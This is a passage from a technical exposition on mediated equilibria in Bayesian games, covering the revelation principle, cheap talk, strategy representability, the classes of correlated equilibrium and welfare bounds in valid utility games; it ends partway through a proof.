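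Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle also holds for Nash equilibrium in games with several stages, with players reporting what they learn at each stage. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, prove that it does not hold in general for sequential equilibrium, even if the mediator can make mistakes as well as the players.

In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees one of two equally likely signals, n or p. The mediator then chooses A or B. Player 1 gains 1 by choosing a different action from the mediator's, but choosing C lowers player 1's payoff by 3, so player 1 would never choose C on purpose. The mediator wants to recommend A or B, have player 1 follow the recommendation, and then choose the same action. For this, the mediator needs player 2 to punish any mismatch. Punishing lowers player 2's payoff unless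 player 1 chose C and saw p, so player 2 will punish only if certain that both happened.

With direct communication player 2 can't be certain, because a player 1 who chose C by mistake would report whatever made punishment least likely, regardless of the signal. Player 2 could therefore give p a probability of at most 1/2. Sugaya and Wolitzky add a message, a "free pass", which means that the mediator will almost certainly ignore any later report from player 1. The mediator sends it only by mistake. A player 1 with a pass has no reason to hide having chosen C, so if player 2 hears "punish", the likeliest explanation is that player 1 received a pass, chose C by mistake and reported it honestly. The threat then works, although the mediator never issues a pass in equilibrium.

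The calculation remains simple even where the direct device fails. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some system of messages achieves an outcome in sequential equilibrium if and only if honest reports and obeyed advice achieve it in a Nash equilibrium where nobody ever takes a "codominated" action. Codominated actions, which Myerson introduced in 1986, are those that no belief could justify, given what the player knows and provided that others will avoid codominated actions later.

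The principle itself still holds for sequential equilibrium in games with one agent, games with only hidden information and games with only hidden actions. It also holds in some models of social learning. A 2014 model by Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry, which can describe an adviser who persuades commuters to try unfamiliar routes, relies on the principle. It is valid there because the commuters don't affect one another's payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky warn in their 2019 draft that it would not be guaranteed if the commuters chose routes repeatedly and held one another up in traffic. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, extend the corresponding notion for a mediator who sees what the players see, which has no honesty constraints, to several stages.

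A lower bound on welfare that holds for every communication equilibrium still holds under sequential rationality, which only removes outcomes from the set. The best equilibrium may be among those removed, however, so a price of stability computed over the whole set can be too optimistic when some type profiles are impossible.

### Doing without the mediator

The principle covers every procedure, including plain conversation, so players talking among themselves can never achieve an outcome that is not a communication equilibrium outcome. Whether they can achieve all of those outcomes without a mediator depends mainly on the number of players.

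With two players of known types, it cannot. Both hear everything that either of them says, so when the talking stops they must play a Nash equilibrium, and all they have gained is a way to choose among Nash equilibria at random. In Chicken this allows a total payoff of at most 9⅓, where a mediator can achieve 10.5. The mediator's advantage lies in telling each player something the other doesn't know. (In the East–West game a mediator is superfluous for reaching the optimum, because B can simply tell A where B is going.)

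When there are more players, they can keep secrets from one another in the mediator's place. Gerardi illustrates this with three players who want to pick one of three action profiles at random, so that player 3 learns only player 3's own action. Player 1 secretly draws two random relabellings of the profiles, a scrambler and a code, and player 2 secretly draws one profile. The players will use the scrambled version of player 2's draw, so none of them knows the chosen profile. Player 1 sends player 2 a single relabelling that scrambles and then encodes, from which player 2 cannot work out the scrambler. Player 2 applies it to the draw and sends the coded result to player 3. Player 1 sends player 3 a key that only converts each coded profile into an action for player 3.

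This works as long as nobody cheats, but player 2 might prefer to pass on a false code. In Imre Bárány's 1992 scheme for games without private information, two players send each message to a third. If the two versions differ, the receiver alerts the others, who check the record and punish the cheat. Gerardi notes that the receiver may not want to alert the others, and they may not want to punish the cheat. In his own scheme, three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a single liar cannot change what the fourth player believes.

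| Players | What plain conversation can replace | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only a public lottery over Nash equilibria | Types known, players fully rational |
| 3 or more | Some communication equilibria, even with sequential rationality | A Bayes–Nash equilibrium exists that is worse for every type of every player, to serve as a punishment |
| 4 or more | Almost all communication equilibria | Nash equilibrium |
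| 5 or more | Almost all communication equilibria, even with sequential rationality | Every type profile has positive probability |

Elchanan Ben-Porath proved the result for three players, and Gerardi proved the one for five. *Universal Mechanisms* (Forges, 1990) establishes the result for four by constructing a single communication scheme that works for every such game and needs only finitely many messages. The word "almost" is needed because the schemes produce only lotteries with rational probabilities.

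These results show that four or more players could, by talking among themselves, reach almost any equilibrium that a malicious or careless mediator could set up. The price of anarchy should therefore be read as describing harm that could arise even without a mediator.

When there are too few players for this, the welfare a mediator adds can be measured by the value of mediation, which Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) define in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* as the highest equilibrium welfare with a mediator divided by the highest with unlimited conversation. For Chicken it is 10.5 divided by 9⅓, or 1.125. They study games where a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver chooses an action. If the receiver has only two actions, the value is 1 for any measure of welfare that rises with both players' payoffs, so neither player can gain from a mediator.

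With three actions, both can gain. Suppose there are three equally likely states, 0, 1 and 2, and three actions with the same numbers. The sender gets 1 if the receiver picks the action that matches the state, and the receiver gets 1 for picking the next number, with 0 following 2. If the receiver learns nothing, each gets 1/3 on average. A mediator can ask the sender for the state and toss a coin to decide whether to recommend the sender's favourite action or the receiver's. A receiver who is told "1" thinks states 0 and 1 are equally likely and can do no better than obey. The sender can do no better than tell the truth, and each now gets 1/2 on average. If the receiver could see the coin, the advice would reveal the state, and the receiver would never pick the sender's favourite.

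The advantage of mediation disappears when more people know the state. Arieli and colleagues point out that the value of mediation is 1 for every measure of welfare once there are three senders, or two if the players can punish a liar.

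## Advice that cannot be drawn up before the types are known

In the volunteers' game, a licensed volunteer who hears "sort" can infer that the other volunteer also has a licence, because otherwise the mediator would have said "drive". A mediator who hears reports can also help when no player's advice reveals anything about anyone else's type. Fujii gives a small example in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*.

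### A rule that strategies follow at most three times in four

Two players each wear red or blue. Each is easygoing or contrary with equal probability, independently of the other, and knows only their own type. Their colours should match unless both are contrary.

| | Player 2 is easygoing | Player 2 is contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is easygoing | Same colour | Same colour |
| Player 1 is contrary | Same colour | Different colours |

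Fujii's example consists only of the types and the advice, and the colours make it easier to remember. Suppose also that both players get 1 if they follow the rule and 0 if they don't, and that welfare is this common payoff.

A mediator who hears reports can make sure the players always succeed. The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose player 1's colour, then gives player 2 the same colour, or the other one if both players reported being contrary. Everyone gets the highest possible payoff, so nobody can gain by lying or disobeying, which makes this a communication equilibrium.

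Player 1's advice is a fair coin toss. So is player 2's, because it is either the same toss or its reverse, and the reverse of a fair coin is also fair. A player who hears "red" therefore still thinks the other is equally likely to be easygoing or contrary. Only the two colours together contain information about the types. (Once the players see each other, a contrary player can work out the other's type, so the secrecy lasts only until then.)

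Now suppose the mediator hears no reports and must choose strategies in advance. A pair of strategies consists of four colours: e₁ and c₁ for player 1 when easygoing and contrary, and e₂ and c₂ for player 2. The rule makes four demands on them:

- e₁ = e₂
- e₁ = c₂
- c₁ = e₂
- c₁ ≠ c₂

If the three equalities hold, all four colours are the same, so c₁ = c₂. Every pair of strategies therefore breaks at least one demand. If both players always wear red, they break only one, so the best pair succeeds for three of the four equally likely type profiles and yields 3/4. No lottery over pairs can do better, so the strategy representability gap of this game is 3/4.

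Letting the mediator hear reports, or even know the types, does not make the worst equilibrium worse. Whatever the types are, a player who changes colour turns success into failure or failure into success. If a piece of advice led to success less than half the time, the player who received it would choose the other colour. Every equilibrium therefore yields at least 1/2, and the players get exactly 1/2 in the equilibrium where each tosses their own coin. When the mediator hears reports, the price of stability rises from 3/4 to 1 and the price of anarchy stays at 1/2.

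### What a lottery over strategies can produce

Let σ be a lottery over strategy profiles. A type-wise distribution π is strategy-representable if there is a σ such that

π(θ; a) = Pr_s∼σ [ s(θ) = a ]

for every type profile θ and every action profile a. The same σ has to work for every type profile. In the colour game it is easy to find a lottery that produces the right colours for any one type profile, but no single lottery does so for all four.

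An equivalent description starts from players who randomise independently. In a type-wise product distribution, each type θ_i of each player i has its own lottery π_i,θᵢ over actions, and the probability of an action profile is the product of the players' separate probabilities:

π(θ; a) = π_1,θ₁(a_1) × … × π_n,θₙ(a_n).

Fujii proves that a type-wise distribution is strategy-representable if and only if it is a finite mixture of type-wise product distributions. In such a mixture, one of the product distributions is drawn with probabilities w_1, …, w_T that do not depend on the types, and the players then randomise according to it.

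A fixed strategy profile is a type-wise product distribution in which each type's lottery puts all its weight on one action. A lottery over strategy profiles is therefore a mixture of product distributions, and the mixture is finite because there are finitely many profiles.

For the other direction, take one product distribution π^t from the mixture. Before the types are known, draw an action for every type of every player, each from that type's own lottery and independently of all the others. The result is a strategy profile s, drawn with probability

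σ^t(s) = ∏_i ∏_θᵢ π^t_i,θᵢ(s_i(θ_i)).

When the type profile is θ, only the action drawn for each player's actual type matters. The probabilities of the draws for the other types sum to 1, so the chance that s(θ) = a is the product of the terms π^t_i,θᵢ(a_i), which is π^t(θ; a). Picking t with probability w_t and then drawing s from σ^t reproduces the whole mixture.

For example, both players could watch a public coin toss and wear red on heads and blue on tails. This is an equal mixture of two product distributions. Each player is equally likely to wear red or blue, as under the mediator who hears reports, but two contrary players now match and so break the rule.

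The equivalence also matters when players learn by repetition, because if they choose independently each day, their record of play is a mixture of this kind.

The conditional independence property is weaker than strategy representability but easily mistaken for it. It holds when, once a player's own type is known, their action gives no further information about the other players' types. Every strategy-representable distribution has this property, because the lottery over strategies does not depend on the types. The converse is false, since the colour mediator's advice has the property but is not strategy-representable. Milchtaich reports that Forges in 1993 and Cotter in 1994 took the property to be sufficient for strategy representability. He refutes this with a mirror image of the colour game, taken from his 2004 paper, where the actions must differ for three type profiles and match for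 the fourth. By his account, Forges corrected the mistake in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006).

### Sealed envelopes

Suppose a mediator draws a strategy for each player in advance and seals the advice for each type in a separate envelope. In the volunteers' game, each volunteer would get two envelopes, marked "licence" and "no licence". Whether the players want to obey can depend on which envelopes they are able to open first.

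If players can open all their envelopes, they know their own type and their whole recommended strategy before deciding what to do. The lottery σ is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium if nobody can gain by disobeying even then:

E_θ∼ρ E_s∼σ [ v_i(θ; s(θ)) ] ≥ E_θ∼ρ E_s∼σ [ v_i(θ; φ(s_i)(θ_i), s_−i(θ_−i)) ]

for every player i and every map φ that replaces each recommended strategy with another. The name comes from the strategic form of a Bayesian game, in which a player's choice is an entire strategy.

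If players can open only the envelope for their true type, they know that type and one recommended action. The corresponding equilibrium is an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. The agent normal form treats each type of a player as a separate player, called an agent, who sees only the advice for that type. Only the agents whose types occur get to play.

In an intermediate case, players can open any one envelope. This amounts to reporting a type to a mediator who has already drawn the strategies. The other players' advice is fixed, so a player who lies only changes which part of their own strategy they see. The equilibria are the strategy-representable communication equilibria, and Fujii shows that these are exactly the outcomes that are both communication equilibria and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria.

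The three conditions differ only in what the disobedient player's action can depend on.

| Envelopes a player can open | Action of a player who deviates | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | φ(s_i)(θ_i) | Strategic-form correlated equilibrium |
| Any one | φ(θ_i, s_i(θ_i′)) | Strategy-representable communication equilibrium |
| Only the one for the true type | φ(θ_i, s_i(θ_i)) | Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium |

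A coordination game of Milchtaich's shows how much it can matter that players cannot open the envelopes for their other types. Two players each get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Player 2 has only one type. Player 1 has two equally likely types, which make no difference to anyone's payoffs. The mediator tosses one coin to choose the advice for player 2 and player 1's first type, and another to choose the advice for player 1's second type. The first type then always matches player 2 and gets 1, while the second type matches half the time and gets 1/2 on average. The second type can't do better after opening only its own envelope, because the two coins are independent. This is therefore an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. But if the second type could open the first type's envelope, or claim to be the first type, it would learn player 2's action and could match it. No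 other lottery can give the two types these unequal expected payoffs in an equilibrium where they can imitate each other, because both types get the same payoff from any given pair of actions.

A player who opens all the envelopes can learn still more, because the pattern among them may be informative even when no single one is. In an example of Fujii's, player 1 has two types and wants to match player 2, who is indifferent and wears red or blue with equal probability. One mediator fills player 1's two envelopes by separate coin tosses. Another puts the same colour in both when player 2's colour is red and different colours when it is blue, using a coin toss to choose the colours. For each type of player 1, the two mediators produce the same distribution of actions. But with the second mediator, a player 1 who opens both envelopes can tell player 2's colour by comparing them. The first lottery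 is therefore a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, but the second is not. A type-wise distribution counts as a strategic-form outcome if at least one of the lotteries that produce it is such an equilibrium.

### A secret in two halves

Fujii uses the same idea to construct an outcome that is both a communication equilibrium and an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium, but that no strategic-form correlated equilibrium can produce. Player 2 has one type and picks a number from 1 to 4. Player 1 picks a number from 0 to 4 and has three equally likely types, called here the guesser, the halver and the sorter. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 whenever the two numbers differ. The guesser gets 1/2 for picking 0, 1 for matching player 2's number, and 0 otherwise. The halver and the sorter each get 1/2 for picking the number shown below, and 0 otherwise.

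| Player 2's number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for the guesser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice for the halver | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice for the sorter | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mediator picks one of the four columns at random and seals the advice in envelopes. If everyone obeys, player 1 always gets 1/2 and player 2 always gets 1. Neither player 2 nor the halver nor the sorter can do better, so only the guesser might want to deviate.

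A guesser who opens the guesser's envelope learns nothing about player 2's number. Picking a number from 1 to 4 would then match it with probability 1/4, worse than the certain 1/2 from picking 0. A guesser who opens the halver's envelope instead learns whether the number is in the lower or upper half, and one who opens the sorter's learns whether it is odd or even. Either way, two numbers remain, and guessing between them yields 1/2 on average, the same as obeying, so one lie is not enough to make disobedience profitable.

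A guesser who opens both of these envelopes knows player 2's number exactly and gets 1. Player 1's expected payoff before learning the type then rises from 1/2 to (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. The mediator can't avoid this by filling the envelopes differently, because player 2's number determines the advice for each of player 1's types. Fujii also shows that no strategic-form correlated equilibrium of this game gives expected payoffs of 1/2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2.

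### How the classes fit together

Forges (1993), in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, compared strategic-form correlated equilibria, agent-normal-form correlated equilibria, communication equilibria and Bayesian solutions, and showed that no two of them are equivalent. (The fifth definition concerns players' beliefs about one another's beliefs.) Forges compared the payoffs that the players can get under each definition. Fujii proves the same order for type-wise distributions:

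- Every strategic-form correlated equilibrium gives both an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium.
- Every agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium gives a Bayesian solution, and every communication equilibrium is one.

A strategic-form equilibrium also gives a communication equilibrium, because a player who holds the whole recommended strategy can get the same result as one who lies to the mediator and then disobeys. The player looks up the advice for the false type and responds to it in the same way. If no deviation is profitable for a player who holds the whole strategy, lying to the mediator and then disobeying isn't profitable either.

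Agent-normal-form correlated equilibria are the Bayesian solutions that are strategy-representable, and communication equilibria are the Bayesian solutions that give players no reason to lie. Neither restriction implies the other. The outcomes described so far show that all the inclusions are strict.

| Outcome | Strategic form | Agent normal form | Communication equilibrium | Bayesian solution |
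|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, halver and sorter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination with two coins | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colour rule always followed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| East–West, with A sent after B | No | No | No | Yes |

In the East–West game, B would lie to a mediator who sent A to the same place as B. No lottery over strategies can always send A where B goes either, because A's strategy cannot depend on B's type.

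These classes coincide when players randomise independently. Fujii shows that a type-wise product distribution in any of these classes is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, and that every Bayes–Nash equilibrium belongs to all of them.

Because of this order, a lower bound on welfare proved for all Bayesian solutions also holds for the other three classes, but one proved only for strategy-representable outcomes need not hold for the mediator in the colour game. The best equilibrium also depends on the class. Fujii finds that in one family of resource-sharing games with independent types, the best strategic-form equilibrium may achieve only 1 − 1/e of OPT, or about 63%.

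Milchtaich draws finer distinctions, sorting mediators by whether their messages depend on the receiver's own type, on other players' types, on chance, or on one another. In games without types, this gives three classes of outcomes, for pure, mixed and correlated equilibria. In games with types, he finds 14 or 15 classes when messages depend on true types, and between 15 and 17 when they depend on reported types. The exact numbers are unknown because he could not determine whether some classes coincide.

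### Which definition to use

The strategic form suits advice that goes out before anyone reports anything, such as a printed set of instructions for every contingency. The mediator doesn't need to learn any types, and players can read all of their own instructions without disrupting the equilibrium. The drawback is the number of strategies. A player with two actions and ten types has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and each additional type doubles that number. Fujii (2023) left open whether an algorithm could always find an approximate strategic-form correlated equilibrium in a reasonable time.

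It is harder to imagine a mediator for the agent normal form. To show players only the advice for their true type, the mediator has to know that type, but must not have used it when drawing the strategies. Fujii argues that a mediator who knows the types could also use them to choose the advice, which leads to Bayesian solutions instead. According to Milchtaich, Myerson also found the assumption unnatural. Milchtaich offers two possible answers. The mediator may learn a player's type after choosing the advice but before sending it. The other answer, which goes back to Cotter, is that different types may perceive the same message differently. For example, a mediator could hand out a sheet with different advice in English and French, and players who read only one of the languages would understand only the advice meant for them. Both answers work, but only in rather special circumstances.

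The theoretical case for the agent normal form does not need a mediator. Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, summarises Aumann's 1987 result that if players share a common prior and each maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Forges (1993) extends this result to players with types and concludes that the agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium expresses the same idea of rationality. Milchtaich instead regards the Bayesian solution as the full extension of Aumann's idea, because it also allows players to have extra information about one another's types. The choice between the two solution concepts depends on whether players can get such information from outside the game.

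Communication equilibria are appropriate when players know things that nobody else can check but can talk to a mediator before acting. Bayesian solutions are appropriate when the mediator can check the types, or when an observer wants to allow for players having learned about one another's types in some unknown way.

In Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's Bayes correlated equilibrium, the mediator may also know facts that affect payoffs and that the players couldn't work out even by pooling everything they know. Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to harvest today, rain is as likely as not, and the farmer gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The farmer has only one type, so a mediator who knows only types can't help, and the expected payoff is 1/2. A mediator who has seen the forecast can raise it to anything up to 1, depending on how accurate the forecast is and how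 much of it the advice reveals.

We can reconcile the two definitions by adding nature to the game as a player who has a type but no choice of action. Nature's type is the state of the world, and a Bayes correlated equilibrium of the original game is a Bayesian solution of the enlarged one. The players' obedience constraints keep the same form, except that the expectation is now also over the state of the world.

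The name "Bayes correlated equilibria" causes some confusion. Fujii uses it for the whole family of definitions and calls the Bergemann–Morris version a "universal Bayesian solution", while Dai and Merotto use it for Bayesian solutions.

### The same game in physics

Physicists studied the colour game before game theorists used it. They call it the CHSH game, after a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2016) connects the two literatures. It uses the CHSH game as an example and gives the same two values, 3/4 for lotteries over strategies and 1 for the best mediator who hears reports.

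In the physical version, two experimenters far apart each choose how to measure a particle. The choice of measurement corresponds to a type, and the result to the advice. Since no signal can travel faster than light, neither result may reveal which measurement the other experimenter chose. Physicists call correlations with this property "non-signalling". Auletta and colleagues identify the property with what game theorists call "belief invariance", which means that advice does not change a player's beliefs about the others' types. With three or more players, they also require that no group can learn about the other players' types by pooling its advice. The colour mediator's advice satisfies this condition.

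If the particles carried instructions that fixed the result of every possible measurement in advance, the results would be strategy-representable and the limit of 3/4 would apply to them. This limit is a Bell inequality, named after John Bell. In 1964 he showed that quantum mechanics predicts results that no such instructions can produce, and experiments have since confirmed these predictions many times.

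Players who share suitably prepared particles can therefore do better than any lottery over strategies, without telling a mediator their types. *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) describes a game where they can succeed every time. Alice is assigned a random row of a three-by-three grid and Bob a random column. Each fills three cells with +1 or −1. The product of Alice's numbers must be +1 and the product of Bob's must be −1. They succeed if their numbers match in the cell where the row and column cross. A strategy for Alice specifies her numbers for every row, so it fills a whole grid, as does a strategy for Bob, which covers every column. The product of all nine numbers is +1 in Alice's grid and −1 in Bob's, so the grids must differ in at least one cell, and the players can succeed in at most eight of the nine cases. With two pairs of entangled particles, they succeed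 in all nine.

Incentives play no part in this game, because players who always get the highest possible payoff have no reason to deviate. Milchtaich is mainly interested in games where incentives matter and a player might gain from seeing the advice meant for their other types. Quantum measurements can help keep that advice hidden, because some are incompatible, so making one prevents a player from learning what another would have shown. But players still choose which measurement to make, and they must have no reason to choose the one meant for a different type, just as a player reporting to a mediator must have no reason to misreport their type.

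## Sharing resources when types are independent

A mediator who hears reports can coordinate players in ways that no lottery over strategies can match. This helped the players in the colour game, but a careless or malicious mediator could also coordinate players badly, and most proofs that equilibria cannot be too bad relied on equilibria being such lotteries. In the large class of games where players share resources and their types are independent, every communication equilibrium still achieves at least half of OPT. Fujii proves this in *The power of mediators* by considering what a player would get from telling the mediator a random lie.

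### Diminishing returns

Two ice-cream sellers each choose a pitch in a town with four neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood is worth 1 to a seller who has it alone. If both sellers reach the same one, they cut prices until neither earns anything there, though the residents still get their ice cream. The table gives the sellers' payoffs, with seller 1's first.

| | Seller 2 in the park (serves 3 and 4) | Seller 2 at the station (serves 1) |
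|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 at the harbour (serves 1 and 2) | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Seller 1 on the hill (serves 3) | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Welfare is the number of neighbourhoods that get ice cream, which is 4 if the sellers choose the harbour and the park, and 2 otherwise.

Let f(X) be the number of neighbourhoods that a set X of pitches covers, and let f(u | X) = f(X ∪ {u}) − f(X) be what pitch u adds to X. This function is monotone, because an extra pitch never reduces coverage. It is also submodular, which means that a pitch adds less when more pitches are already in use:

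f(u | X) ≥ f(u | Y) whenever X is contained in Y and u is not in Y.

The station, for example, adds 1 if nobody else is trading and nothing if a seller is at the harbour. The definition also applies to sets that can't occur, such as the harbour and the hill together, which would cover three neighbourhoods but need two copies of seller 1. Fujii points this out in a 2025 talk, and the proof depends on such sets.

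*Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) introduced valid utility games, which have this structure, and applied them to facility location, traffic routing and auctions. Welfare in these games is W(a) = f({a_1, …, a_n}) for some non-negative, monotone and submodular f, and the payoffs satisfy two conditions.

- Total utility: the payoffs add up to at most W(a).
- Marginal contribution: each player i gets at least f(a_i | a_−i), the amount by which i's action raises welfare given what the others do.

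The sellers satisfy both. Their payoffs never exceed the number of neighbourhoods served, and each seller gets exactly what their pitch adds. (A game where this holds exactly is a basic utility game.)

The conditions barely restrict how players split a resource that several of them have chosen. If two players choose the same resource, neither adds any value there, because the other would cover it anyway. They can therefore share its value equally, as the volunteers do, or one can take all of it, as A does in the East–West game, or both can get nothing, as the sellers do.

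The class excludes games in which players need to match each other. In the colour game, whatever colour one player wears, the other might wear one that makes them fail. Since f is monotone, each player's choice must then be worth 0 on its own. By submodularity, two such choices are worth at most 0 together, but the players sometimes succeed and get 1.

### Half the optimum when everyone knows the types

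Vetta proved that every Nash equilibrium of a valid utility game achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare. The argument also works when a mediator draws advice a from a correlated equilibrium. Let a* be a welfare-maximising action profile, and suppose each player considers ignoring the advice and playing a*_i, their own part of a*.

1. By the total utility condition, E W(a) ≥ Σ_i E v_i(a).
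2. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching to a*_i, so this sum is at least Σ_i E v_i(a*_i, a_−i).
3. By the marginal contribution condition, that is at least Σ_i E f(a*_i | a_−i).
4. By submodularity, each term falls or stays the same if we measure the contribution of a*_i against a larger set. Use all the equilibrium actions a_1, …, a_n, including the one player i would have given up, together with the optimal actions a*_1, …, a*_{i−1} of the players earlier in the list.
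5. The sum now telescopes. It starts with the equilibrium actions, adds a*_1, then a*_2 and so on, and records the gain each time. The total is the gain from adding all of a* at once, E f({a*_1, …, a*_n} | {a_1, …, a_n}).
6. By monotonicity, the combined set is worth at least W(a*), so the total is at least W(a*) − E W(a).

Put together, E W(a) ≥ W(a*) − E W(a), and so E W(a) ≥ ½ W(a*).

The example of the sellers shows that this bound can't be improved. The hill and the station form an equilibrium with welfare 2. Seller 1 earns 1 on the hill and would also earn 1 at the harbour, where only neighbourhood 2 is free of competition, so moving would gain it nothing. The same is true of seller 2. Adding the harbour to the hill and the station raises coverage from 2 to 3, and then adding the park raises it to 4. Every inequality in the proof is an equality here, and welfare is exactly half of the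 optimum.

This doesn't depend on the sellers being indifferent. If neighbourhoods 1 and 3 are worth 1.1 each, both sellers strictly prefer to stay where they are, since each earns 1.1 and would earn 1 by moving. Welfare is then 2.2 out of a possible 4.2, or 52%, and a smaller premium brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 50%.

Steps 3 to 6 don't use the equilibrium at all. They show that, for any action profile a whatsoever,

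Σ_i v_i(a*_i, a_−i) ≥ W(a*) − W(a).

Roughgarden calls an inequality of this kind smoothness. The general version multiplies the two terms on the right by constants λ and μ, which are both 1 here. The proof uses equilibrium only in step 2, which requires only that following the advice be at least as good for the player as one fixed action chosen before hearing it. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, observes that a bound for Nash equilibria means little if players never reach one, and uses smoothness to extend such bounds to correlated equilibria and to players who are still learning.

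### Giving the players types

The simplest way to model private types is to let a player's type determine which actions the player has. A volunteer without a licence has only "sort", and a B of type East has only "go East". A_i^θᵢ denotes the actions available to player i with type θ_i. Fujii notes that any Bayesian game fits this description, because we can label each action with the type that takes it and treat "sort, as a licensed volunteer" and "sort, as an unlicensed volunteer" as different actions. The payoffs v_i(a) then depend on types only through the labels.

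The restrictive assumption is that the same monotone submodular function f must give the welfare for every type profile. A Bayesian valid utility game has such an f and also satisfies the total utility and marginal contribution conditions for every type profile. In the volunteer example, f is the number of tasks that get done. In Fujii's other examples, commuters with private schedules choose trains, and devices with private locations and demands choose base stations.

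Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, studies a case where types are more than a list of available actions. Players divide their effort among projects, and each player's abilities and total supply of effort are private. A project's value is a concave function of the total effort put into it, weighted by ability, and the contributors share this value in proportion to their weighted effort. The game is valid because, when the function is concave, a player's proportional share is never less than their marginal contribution. For example, suppose a project's value is the square root of the total, and you contribute 1 unit while the others contribute 3. The project is worth 2 and you receive a quarter of that, or 1/2, but you added only 2 − √3, or about 0.27.

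It isn't enough for the game to be valid at each type profile separately. Suppose ten players each privately draw a digit at random, and each gets 1 for naming the last digit of the sum of all ten. If everyone knew the digits, welfare would just count the correct answers, which is as well-behaved a function as one could ask for. But when the digits are private, the value of answering "7" depends on other people's types, and no single f can assign it a value. A player's own digit reveals nothing about the last digit of the sum, so without a mediator each player is right one time in ten. Expected welfare is 1, where OPT is 10. The types are independent, and an equilibrium still achieves only a tenth of the optimum. (Fujii makes the same point with an example in which the types are correlated.)

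### Imagining the other players' types

The proof for known types fails at step 2 when types are private, because the best action profile a^θ depends on the whole type profile θ, and a player who knows only θ_i can't determine their own action in it.

Roughgarden and Syrgkanis independently found a way around this for Bayes–Nash equilibria. The player draws types for the others from the prior and plays their own part of the profile that would be optimal if those types were real. Suppose the optimum has volunteer 1 driving whenever both volunteers hold a licence. A licensed volunteer 2 using this method draws an unlicensed partner with probability 1/3, in which case they drive, and otherwise they sort.

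The same argument covers any lottery σ over strategy profiles, as long as no player can gain by switching to a fixed strategy of their own. If θ′_−i are the invented types, then

E_θ E_s∼σ [ v_i(s(θ)) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_s∼σ [ v_i(a_i^(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ), s_−i(θ_−i)) ].

On the right, the player responds to imagined opponents while facing real ones. But the real types θ_−i and the invented types θ′_−i follow the same distribution, and neither depends on θ_i, because the prior is independent. We can therefore exchange them without changing the expectation:

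E_θ E_s∼σ [ v_i(s(θ)) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_s∼σ [ v_i(a_i^θ, s_−i(θ′_−i)) ].

Now player i plays their part of a^θ while the others follow s(θ′). Both profiles are the same for every i, so steps 3 to 6 apply with s(θ′) replacing the equilibrium actions and a^θ replacing a*. The result is again one half of OPT. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) calls the exchange a "black-box translation", which removes a bidder's need to know the other bidders' valuations.

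Syrgkanis starts from games where every type has the same actions, and the proof must use the equilibrium condition twice. After the exchange, the term to be subtracted is the welfare of players whose types are θ but who act as if their types were θ′. Syrgkanis bounds this term by noting that no type of any player gains by behaving like another type. In the version with labelled actions, each action already includes the type that takes it, so this step is unnecessary.

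Fujii writes that nobody had written out the proof for general Bayesian valid utility games, even for Bayes–Nash equilibria, although Syrgkanis had obtained the bound of one half for the effort games. Because the proof requires so little of σ, it also covers strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria.

### Why an honest report isn't enough

Now let the mediator hear reports and choose the advice from a type-wise distribution π. The obvious way to adapt the argument is for player i to report honestly, imagine types for the others, and play their part of the resulting optimum regardless of the advice. After the same exchange, this gives

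E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(a) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ) [ v_i(a_i^θ, a_−i) ].

The inequality is correct but no longer useful, because the lottery on the right depends on i. With three players, the actions that each of them faces come from these lotteries:

| Player | Lottery behind the others' actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | π(θ_1, θ′_2, θ′_3) |
| 2 | π(θ′_1, θ_2, θ′_3) |
| 3 | π(θ′_1, θ′_2, θ_3) |

The telescoping sum adds the players' optimal actions one after another to a single set of equilibrium actions. Here there are three different sets, so the gains are measured from different starting points and their sum doesn't telescope.

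A lottery over strategies avoids this problem because player i's type affects only player i's own action, which the deviation replaces. Everyone else's actions are already part of s(θ′). Under π, the mediator can use player i's report to influence the other players' actions. For example, the East–West mediator sends A after B, so an honest B of either type gets 0, even though A goes to each place half the time. The gap in the proof therefore reflects a real problem, and a player needs some way to stop the mediator from using their report against them.

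### Telling the mediator a random lie

Players in a communication equilibrium do have such a way, because they can lie to the mediator. In Fujii's argument, player i invents an entire type profile θ′, including a new type for themselves. The player reports θ′_i to the mediator, keeps θ′_−i private, ignores the mediator's advice, and plays their part of the optimum for their true type and θ′_−i.

This plan may be foolish, but the proof only uses the fact that, in equilibrium, it is no better than honesty and obedience. Let π be any communication equilibrium.

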